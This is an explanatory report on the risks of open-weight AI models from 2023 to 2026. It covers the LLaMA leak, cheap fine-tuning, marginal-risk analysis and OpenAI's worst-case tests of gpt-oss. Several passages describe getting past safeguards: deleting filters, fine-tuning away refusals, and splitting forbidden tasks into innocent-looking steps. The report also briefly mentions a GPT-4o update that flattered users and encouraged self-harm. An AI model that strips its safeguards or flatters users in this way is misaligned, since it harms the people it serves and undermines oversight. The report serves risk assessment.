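# Concerns about the open-weight language and image models of 2023: cyberattacks, misuse, knowledge work and culture

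## What was released in 2023, and what did people fear?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Between August 2022 and the end of 2023, companies and research institutes published the weights of several capable language and image models. The weights of another influential language model, Meta's LLaMA, were leaked to the public. People could run these models on their own computers, alter them and share copies without asking a company or being monitored by one.

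The releases came in the first year of public excitement and alarm about generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. OpenAI had opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. During 2023 security researchers, police analysts, two US senators and a large group of academics warned that language models, particularly freely downloadable ones, would help fraudsters, hackers and propagandists. Other commentators feared for office jobs, illustrators' incomes and the variety of human culture. Only some of these worries were about publishing weights. The rest would have arisen even if every model had stayed on its developer's servers, so a rule against publishing weights would have done little about them.

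### Downloading a model and using a service

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word (a "token"), is to follow a given text. Repeating this calculation produces sentences. The result depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts over an enormous quantity of text until the predictions are good. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion also consists of weights, but it uses them to turn random noise, step by step, into a picture that fits a written description. In both cases the finished weights are a file, and anyone with that file and a fairly short program to run it has the model.

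Training a language model takes far more computing power than running the finished model. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that training its largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 21 days on 2,048 data-centre graphics processors. The finished 13-billion-weight version ran on a single graphics processor. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore gives recipients the result of the training, and they need only enough computing power to run the model.

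With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights. The user sends a request through a website or a programming interface (an API), and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer. The developer can therefore screen requests and answers, keep logs, suspend accounts, retrain the model, or switch it off. The developer can do none of this when the model runs on the user's own machine.

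In 2023 almost everybody called the downloadable models "open source", but the label was contentious. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected when Meta applied the term to LLaMA's successor. The Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* explained that an open-source licence must not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of activity. Meta's licence did, because companies with 700 million or more monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, a threshold that seemed to shut out a few of its social media rivals (Fortune, 2023). More fundamentally, weights cannot be read the way a programmer reads source code to learn how a program works and rebuild it, and without the training data and training code nobody can reproduce the model from scratch. "Open-weight" is the more exact term for most of the models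 discussed here, although the people quoted below usually wrote "open source" when they meant public weights.

### From Stable Diffusion to the LLaMA leak

The image models came first. On 22 August 2022 the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. OpenAI offered its comparable image model, DALL-E, only as a service. The crucial difference, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), was that Stability AI had "released the whole thing". The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer already had. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the licence allowed commercial use and made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically, and the software included a safety classifier that removed unwanted images by default. Users could readily adjust the classifier's settings or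 delete it, since it ran on their own computers. Independent programmers soon added their own tools, and in July 2023 Stability AI released a larger successor, SDXL.

Downloadable language models existed before 2023, among them BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, but Touvron and colleagues judged that none of them could compete with the best closed models. Meta's LLaMA, announced on 24 February 2023, could. It came in four sizes, from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and Meta reported that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times as large, on most standard tests. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the release as a way to let researchers without large computing facilities study such models. Researchers had to apply for the weights, Meta approved them case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use.

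The arrangement lasted a week, until somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan on 3 March. The files were shared as a torrent, so users' computers passed pieces directly to one another and there was no central copy to delete. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had the official version, compared it with the leaked files and said in The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* that they matched. Meta sent takedown requests, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and the code-hosting site GitHub complied, but the torrent kept circulating. A Meta spokesperson defended the approach in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, saying that it let the company "balance responsibility and openness".

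Meta may not have guarded the weights well in the first place. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* relayed comments from Reddit users that Meta had approved applicants without asking much. The article also cited the precedent of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in February 2019 and then released in stages, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce false messages. Four years later, the far stronger LLaMA was in general circulation, though nobody had decided to release it to the public.

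### Why an ordinary laptop was enough

Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" on using LLaMA, and that most people did not own a machine able to run the largest version. This was true of that version, which had 65 billion parameters, but hardware stopped being the main constraint on using the smaller ones within about a week of the leak.

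The reason is a matter of memory. Producing each token takes a calculation that involves all the weights, so a computer needs to keep all of them in fast working memory. Developers normally store a weight as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. Seven billion weights at 2 bytes each take 14 gigabytes, more than most laptops could spare in 2023. But the weights tolerate rounding. If a programmer rounds every weight to one of just 16 levels, 4 bits (half a byte) are enough to record it, and 7 billion weights take 3.5 gigabytes. The name for this rounding is quantization. It costs some accuracy, usually not much at 4 bits. In general:

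memory in gigabytes ≈ weights in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, smallest | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| LLaMA, second size | 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| LLaMA, largest | 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |
| GPT-3 (closed) | 175 billion | 350 GB | 87.5 GB |

On 10 March 2023 Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, published llama.cpp, a free program that ran LLaMA in this 4-bit form on a MacBook. Willison had the 7-billion-parameter model working on a laptop that night and the 13-billion-parameter model the next morning. The files he described in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023) were 4 gigabytes and just under 8. They were slightly larger than the figures in the table because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights. Within days other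 hobbyists had the smallest model running on a Pixel phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. These were stunts, since at ten seconds per token the Raspberry Pi would take about 17 minutes to produce a paragraph of a hundred tokens. The laptop version was practical, and Willison wrote that he had expected to wait years for it.

### Fine-tuning, and the models that followed

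Unlike a chatbot, Meta's original LLaMA just continued whatever text it received, so it might follow a question with an answer or with more questions. The Verge's reporter compared it to an apartment block with power and plumbing but no doors or furniture.

To fine-tune a model, someone collects a few thousand examples of the behaviour they want, typically requests paired with good answers, and resumes training on those examples alone. This shifts the weights slightly, until the model is likely to give answers of that kind. Because the model has already learned grammar and general knowledge, fine-tuning takes hours, where the original training took weeks. The procedure is the same whatever the examples contain, so people can use it to make a model answer customers politely or comply with requests that its developer had trained it to refuse.

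On 13 March, ten days after the leak, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University described *Alpaca*, a version of the smallest LLaMA that they had cheaply fine-tuned to follow instructions. They started from 175 examples written by people and had one of OpenAI's closed models, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight rented processors and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

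The near-tie is limited evidence that the two models were equally good, because Alpaca's own makers did the judging and the test requests were everyday ones such as writing an email. The group also admitted that Alpaca made things up more often than the OpenAI model did. The $600 was not the full cost of producing such a model, since Meta had paid for the original training and OpenAI's model had written the training examples. But it was the cost to anyone building on that work, so it is the relevant figure for judging who could misuse the technology.

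Taori and colleagues expected their recipe to enable more people, "including bad actors", to build harmful models, but argued that it would also prompt defensive work. Their public demonstration had a content filter and a hidden statistical mark in its output, and they acknowledged that people could get around both once they held the weights or trained their own model. They soon took the demonstration down, citing hosting costs and the inadequacy of the filter, but the recipe and training data stayed public.

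According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news account of the leak, a 4chan user named Alfredo Ortega turned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA into a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, which users prompted to produce hate speech. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo listed five recent open models or chatbots, including Dolly and StableLM, in their essay *Open-Source LLMs*. They wrote that a person could customise an existing model "on a mid-priced laptop in a few hours".

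After the March leak, companies began to release model weights deliberately, and by late September this was an ordinary way to launch a product. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, in sizes up to 70 billion weights. It included versions fine-tuned for conversation, and its licence allowed most businesses to use it. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released a version of Falcon with 40 billion weights in May and one with 180 billion in September. In late September the Paris start-up Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, which beat the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on the company's tests. Mistral used a standard open-source licence with no condition about the number of users, and announced the model by posting a torrent link.

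### The warnings

The first warnings came within days of the leak. "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," wrote the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish in a post quoted by The Verge. (Phishing is the use of fake messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money.) Spam had always been cheap to send in bulk, but tailoring messages to individual victims was expensive because somebody had to write each one. A language model that costs nothing per message removes that constraint. Willison, who was delighted to have the model on his laptop, listed romance scams, trolling, disinformation and automated radicalisation among its possible harms. He thought companies such as OpenAI had provided a "thin layer of defence" by controlling how people used their models, and that models on private computers lacked even that.

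Specialists in AI policy worried about the release process as much as about spam. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up with the worst of both worlds, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried about undiscovered abilities. Since developers did not fully know what their models could do, he wrote, "the more models are out there, the more you're rolling the dice". Clark's company sells access to closed models, which is a reason to treat his preference for control with some caution, but it does not refute his argument. Some people were sceptical from the start, including the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who could find no documented cases of the malicious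 use that others kept predicting.

On 27 March 2023 Europol, the European Union's police agency, published the results of workshops in which its specialists had tested how criminals could use ChatGPT. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) covers phishing, the impersonation of a particular person's writing style, propaganda and malicious code. The specialists found that ChatGPT could write convincing messages for someone with only basic English, without the spelling mistakes that used to expose many frauds. It could also produce simple malicious programs for people who could not code. Its safeguards were easy to bypass, for example by splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking steps. When OpenAI released the newer GPT-4, the specialists repeated their requests and all of them still worked. They conceded that the information was already freely available on the internet, but thought the model provided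 it faster and with step-by-step guidance.

All of this concerned a closed model. Europol's findings are good evidence that language models can assist crime, and that keeping the weights private had not prevented it. Only one passage was relevant to future public weights. In it, Europol foresaw "dark LLMs", chatbots with no safeguards, hosted on hidden websites or trained on harmful material, which might become a criminal business of their own. Someone selling such a chatbot would need a model to start from, and could use a downloaded one.

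On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, took up the argument in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They were the two senior members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. They called the leak regrettable but predictable. They wrote that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how little protection there was around the release, and that the company seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They argued that, at that stage of the technology, a developer could update and control a centralised model in response to abuse, whereas an open one "will always be available to bad actors".

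People used Stable Diffusion to make violent images and pornographic fakes of real people. ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as someone's son who needs money to get out of trouble, but LLaMA wrote it. People also used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford took its Alpaca model offline.

The examples vary in strength. The senators wrote that pornographic deepfakes feature women "96% of the time", but the headline of the article they cited gives 96 per cent as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. The article dates from 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion. The test with the son's note compared a finished product with a raw model that had never been trained to refuse. It showed that LLaMA came without safeguards, which Meta could have partly fixed before release. It did not show how long such safeguards would last once users could fine-tune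 the model. The senators cited Europol for the claim that people had misused ChatGPT, but that evidence fits poorly with their confidence in centralised control.

Blumenthal and Hawley also conceded that open-source software and open data are an extraordinary resource for science. They accepted that public access lets a larger community find and fix a model's flaws, permits research that closed systems make difficult, and can keep a few corporations from dominating the field. They then asked Meta nine questions, to be answered by 15 June. They mainly wanted to know what risk assessment the company had done before the release, how it had vetted the researchers, what it had done since the leak to track or limit misuse, whether it had trained LLaMA to resist use in fraud and cybercrime, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API or a restricted environment instead.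 They also asked at what level of capability Meta would decide that a model should not be public.

In September 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper led from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They wrote that publishing models had so far done more good than harm, and that the models of the time were arguably not capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their gravest example was a future model that might help people without expertise to obtain known biological weapons, or help to create new ones.

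Seger and colleagues argued that once the weights are out, users can disable the developer's safeguards, and no existing method could reliably stop them. Users can also fine-tune the model to add dangerous abilities that it lacked when the developer tested it, so a reassuring safety test before release may be a poor guide to the versions in circulation afterwards. Nor can the developer take back a release. Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to favour defenders, because people find and repair flaws and users install the repairs. Seger and colleagues expected this to work less well for AI models. Investigating a flaw in a model takes a lot of resources, there is often no simple repair, and a criminal who profits from the flaw will not install one. They recommended risk assessments that cover what a user could do by fine-tuning, release in stages, supervised access for researchers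 and auditors, and government oversight where the stakes are high enough.

The argument holds only to the extent that models acquire the dangerous abilities in question and that publishing the models makes those abilities easier to use. Both were still uncertain in 2023.

### Which fears depend on public weights

Three features of public weights account for most of what was specific to openness in these warnings. (A later academic paper counted five distinctive properties of open models, some of them benefits.)

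The operator of a closed service can notice that one account has requested thousands of variations on an email from a bank, and can close the account, but a person who runs a downloaded model leaves no such trace. Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Stanford could switch off its Alpaca demonstration because it ran on Stanford's machines, while Meta's takedown requests removed only some copies of LLaMA. Users can also remove the safeguards, either by deleting a filter, as with Stable Diffusion, or by fine-tuning the model to undo its trained refusals. Schneier and Waldo added that there may be no one to hold responsible for misuse of open models, and that because so many people in so many countries were modifying them, governments could regulate only how people used the technology and no longer how they developed it.

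Closed models can also produce phishing messages, malicious code and disinformation, and Europol's specialists got all three from ChatGPT. When a model's weights are public, people who misuse it are harder to catch and stop, but how much this matters depends on how well the closed services were already doing both. The difference is clearer for sexual images of real people, because a company can refuse to produce them on its own service but cannot control a model on somebody's home computer.

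The fears about work and culture mostly don't depend on whether a model's weights are open. An employer who replaces a copywriter with a chatbot saves much the same amount whether the firm subscribes to a closed model or downloads an open one. Openness also has little to do with whether office workers become more productive or merely produce more text, except in so far as free models bring the price down. Nor does it have much to do with the worry that writing and images will become more alike because millions of people take suggestions from a handful of models, or with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's broader warning that machines would begin to produce the stories and laws that people live by. Openness might even reduce uniformity a little, since people can fine-tune an open model into many different ones. Artists objected that developers of both closed and open image models trained on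 their work without asking, but only an open model lets a stranger fine-tune a private copy to imitate one living illustrator and share the result.

### Who publishes the leading open-weight models in late 2026

The companies that started the argument no longer lead the field. Meta published its last Llama models in April 2025. By late 2026 the most popular open models come mostly from China. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek hold most of the top places on Hugging Face, according to the company's autumn survey, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the platform's downloads over the year to July, the largest share of any country, according to *China Focus* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua. American companies are trying to catch up. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes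 models from the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI company Reflection that businesses can run on their own servers.

The strongest of these models is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November 2026. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. Its predecessor from July, Kimi K3, already had 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. That is too much for a laptop, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could run the model on rented servers. Individuals can still run smaller models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which would need about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits and gained popularity faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face.

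Hugging Face's survey estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by two to five months on some tests. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting out advanced chips and American developers have made it harder to train new models on their models' answers. The Alpaca group used that training method in 2023. On the index the article cites, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65.

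Chinese companies may not keep publishing their best models either. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that it would release the weights of its top model for the first time. In November it offered the next one, Qwen4-Max, only by monthly subscription and gave no plan for releasing its weights, the Korean news site OhmyNews reported in *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. The older Qwen weights remain in circulation, along with more than 170,000 models that other developers have built from them.

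## How can one tell whether openness itself adds risk?

Europol's specialists got ChatGPT, a closed model, to write phishing messages, and the two senators feared that criminals would use LLaMA to do the same. Testing whether the public weights made fraud worse would require comparing the fraud that happens with them against the fraud that would have happened anyway. Few of the people giving warnings in 2023 attempted this. In February 2024, 25 researchers proposed a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024). They defined the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow.

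The group included Kapoor and Narayanan, who had doubted the early warnings, and people from Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, all of which publish, host or promote open models. Some members therefore had an interest in a verdict that favoured open models. The method still produced an unfavourable verdict in one case.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their procedure from threat modelling, the way computer security specialists work out who might attack a system and how. The analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

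1. **Threat.** Say who would do the harm, by what method and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government agency work differently.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law, and how well it works.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open models add to all this. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little. If the comparison is with a closed model, check how well that model's safeguards work in practice.
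5. **Ease of new defence.** Consider how defenders could respond to the added risk, including with AI of their own.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the analysis takes for granted, for example about how fast models will improve.

Whether a phishing email does harm depends in large part on things other than the model. The email has to get past the filter, persuade the reader and bring in money that the criminal can collect, and defenders can intervene at any of those points.

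### Targeted phishing as a worked example

Imagine a gang that writes to employees of small firms. Each email poses as one of the firm's real suppliers and asks for the next payment to go to a new bank account. The gang has little technical skill and not much money. That is the threat, and a simple sum gives its size:

expected monthly loss = emails sent × share that succeed × loss per success

The figures that follow are invented. Writing by hand, the gang sends 2,000 emails a month, of which 0.5 per cent succeed, each worth $4,000. With a closed chatbot it sends 10,000, and it would send more if the operator didn't keep closing its accounts. These two cases are the existing risk. The success rate is only 0.5 per cent because of existing defences, mainly email filters and employees who telephone the supplier to check. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, filters can catch phishing emails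 whether a person or a machine wrote them. Better prose may therefore not raise the success rate much.

Now a developer publishes the weights of a model that writes as well as the chatbot. The gang no longer needs an account that someone could close, and it sends 20,000 emails. Some months later, the email providers tighten their filters in response.

| Situation (invented figures) | Emails a month | Share that succeed | Successes | Monthly loss |
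|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails written by hand | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | $40,000 |
| Closed chatbot | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | $200,000 |
| Open model | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | $400,000 |
| Open model, tighter filters | 20,000 | 0.3% | 60 | $240,000 |

Compared with the closed chatbot alone, the open model adds $200,000 a month in losses at first and $40,000 once the filters have improved. But the $40,000 figure is correct only if the providers tightened their filters because of the open model. If they would have done so anyway, monthly losses from the chatbot alone would have fallen to $120,000, and the open model adds another $120,000.

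The result also holds only if the gang's sole limit is the number of emails it can send. If it controls only enough bank accounts to collect 50 payments a month, another 10,000 emails bring in no extra money. If the chatbot's operator was never very good at spotting fraud, the gang was already sending 20,000 emails, and the release again adds nothing. But a free model might draw ten new gangs into the business, in which case the estimate is far too low. Showing that an open model can write a convincing phishing email therefore establishes very little about marginal risk.

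### How seven earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and rated how fully it dealt with each step. Hazell wrote about targeted phishing, Musser about disinformation, Gopal and colleagues about biological weapons, Ovadya and Whittlestone about voice-cloning scams, Lakatos about non-consensual intimate imagery, and Thiel and colleagues about child sexual abuse material. For cyberattacks, they chose the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues and judged it only on that topic.

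| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell | full | partial | none | none | partial | none |
| Seger and colleagues | partial | none | partial | none | partial | none |
| Musser | full | partial | none | none | partial | full |
| Gopal and colleagues | full | none | partial | none | none | none |
| Ovadya and Whittlestone | full | partial | partial | partial | partial | full |
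| Lakatos | full | partial | none | partial | partial | none |
| Thiel and colleagues | full | full | full | full | full | full |

Of the seven studies, only the one by Thiel and colleagues covered everything, and four offered no evidence of marginal risk. Hazell, for instance, did not examine how well the protections in email services and operating systems work, or how an open model would help anyone get past them. Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. The reviewers objected that writing is probably the smaller expense, since a propagandist also has to maintain false accounts and keep them from being shut down.

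In their study of biological weapons, Gopal and colleagues at MIT drew the most far-reaching conclusion, in effect advising policymakers to ban open models. But they had not compared what their participants learned from a model with what people can find online. The research organisation RAND and OpenAI both made that comparison soon afterwards. According to a blog post by Kapoor and colleagues about their paper, neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet. Both studies date from January 2024, so they are weak evidence about the much stronger models released since.

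Kapoor and colleagues concluded that for most kinds of misuse the research was too limited to show how much risk open models added. In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery.

In the table, "none" means that the study lacks something, not that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete analysis need not be flawed, but that it cannot by itself show an increase in risk. It also cannot show that there was no increase. They added that a low marginal risk today would not guarantee a low one later, and that their method covers only known threats and does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

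Researchers disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues wanted governments to have sufficient justification before imposing heavy burdens on open developers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argued that developers should publish weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be managed. They also warned against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. Their position is stronger where the possible harm is very grave, because a developer who waits can still publish later but cannot take the weights back after publishing. The case for waiting is weaker for harms like phishing, where the losses are limited and defenders can learn from them.

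### The baseline that keeps moving

Suppose a government permits any open release that adds no more than 10 per cent to the losses already possible. In the phishing example, losses start at $200,000 a month with the closed chatbot. If each new open model adds the full 10 per cent and then becomes part of the baseline for the next, the monthly loss after *n* releases is $200,000 × 1.1ⁿ. After ten releases, losses have more than doubled to about $519,000 a month, even though every developer has obeyed the rule.

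The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, called this the "boiling frog" problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated the warning when discussing open-weight models. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger made a similar argument in a newsletter post called *marginal risk is bs*. He argued that a developer can make each step look safer by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that if ten companies each add 1 per cent in a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent. He also objected on moral grounds, arguing that a laboratory with a 1 per cent chance every month of starting a pandemic is not excused because another laboratory is just as careless.

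Open weights make the problem worse because a published model stays in the baseline for good, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous and so lower the baseline again. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects justifying each open release by comparing it with the previous one.

Closed developers make similar comparisons. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety policies let them relax their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but worries that companies will misjudge their competitors' models and that one careless developer could lead many others to lower their standards at once.

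The usual reply is to measure against a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 review of developers' safety policies, contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers were inconsistent about which one they meant. In the example, the obvious fixed baseline is the losses caused by the gang that writes its emails by hand, and losses after the tenth release are about 13 times as high.

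A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that it could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards. It also doesn't measure what the developer's restraint would achieve. If nine similar models are already public, withholding the tenth prevents only the risk that model would add, however large the total. A developer therefore needs the moving baseline to judge the effect of its own decision. Someone also has to track the total risk, and since no single company can reduce it by holding back, that is more naturally a job for governments or for companies acting together.

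The calculation above assumes that defences do not improve. If email filters improve enough to offset the harm each new model would add, total losses will not grow. Whether defenders keep up is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between kinds of misuse.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is of limited use when users can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and three OpenAI colleagues tested what an attacker could do with the model. Before the release, they trained the larger gpt-oss model further, first to stop it refusing and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the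 attacker was an expert team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Comparing the result with o3 therefore roughly tested absolute danger, while comparing it with the open models tested marginal risk.

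In biology, the specially trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On other tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests an existing open model came close to the ordinary version of gpt-oss.

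The cybersecurity tests consisted of hacking puzzles and simulated computer networks. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the puzzles, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated attacks without hints. The extra training made little difference. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability publicly available but would not significantly advance the frontier. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

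The researchers did not give the rival open models the same training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and probably overestimated what gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because their training data were limited and their software tools simple. They measured test scores but did not study how much a higher score would increase harm, given existing defences.

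OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this kind of approach for depending on "a moving target" and on a company's internal rules, without outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Wallace and colleagues recognised the problem of the moving baseline themselves, and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release adding much risk.

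### Which attackers to plan for

The gpt-oss researchers imagined an attacker with money and expertise, but the phishing gang in the example has neither. A release might greatly help one of these attackers and barely help the other. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to make this part of the analysis more systematic.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish four types of user in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Ordinary users run a model unmodified and use published tricks to get around its safeguards. Skilled developers can fine-tune it with public tools on a single powerful machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build other software around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the original developer's. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer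 of open models.

Its main point is that these groups help one another. One capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could make it do. They also want a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot choose who uses an open model.

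The point about ordinary users applies mostly to smaller models. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the largest open models take so much computing power that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

Tse and colleagues also propose basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed ones. Models that surpass the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, and models well below them would get a lighter check. This baseline again moves as closed models improve, so they add that developers should periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

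Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes the attacker in more detail, by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would specify these six attributes before testing a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise one company can test for a lone amateur and another for a state weapons programme, and both can report that the risk is low. The phishing gang would rank near the bottom for technical skill and money, so a test designed around a team with a million-dollar computing budget would be a poor guide to how much the model would help the gang.

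## Can misuse be controlled once the weights are public?

A phishing gang that downloads a model instead of using a closed chatbot can be limited only by choices the developer made before release or by other businesses, such as the websites that host model files and the firms that rent out computers. Most of these limits hinder amateurs more than well-equipped groups.

### What the developer gives up

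Besides their test for marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues listed five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Each property takes a different control away from the developer.

| Property of open models | Control the developer loses | What can still limit misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Broader access | Choosing and vetting users | Users need some skill and enough computing power |
| Customisability | Deciding what the model will refuse to do | Retraining takes data and expertise |
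| Local use | Filtering requests and answers | Whoever runs the model can add filters |
| No recall | Withdrawing or repairing a faulty model | Hosting sites can stop further downloads |
| No monitoring | Noticing abuse and closing accounts | Companies that run the model for customers can watch their own services |

People can run an open model on their own machines, on general-purpose computers rented from a cloud company, or through a service that runs the model for them. By default, the developer sees none of this use. But a service that runs the model knows which model its customers are using, and it could agree with the developer to watch for abuse.

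That possibility matters more than it did in 2023, because the strongest open models no longer fit on a laptop. The German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running GLM-5.3, a model with 753 billion weights that Z.ai published in August 2026. A gang without such hardware has to rent it or use a hosting service, so at least one company could notice the misuse.

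The same five properties are useful to people with no bad intentions. A hospital can analyse patients' records without sending them to an AI company. Researchers can simulate how people behave online, including their insults, without filters that would suppress the results. Scientists can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, which they can't do with a closed model once the company has retired it. Any measure that restores the developer's control would take away some of these benefits.

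### Withdrawing a model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. People were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to take it back.

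Tse and colleagues add that when many businesses build products on the same open model, they all inherit its flaws, and a corrected version helps only those that choose to install it.

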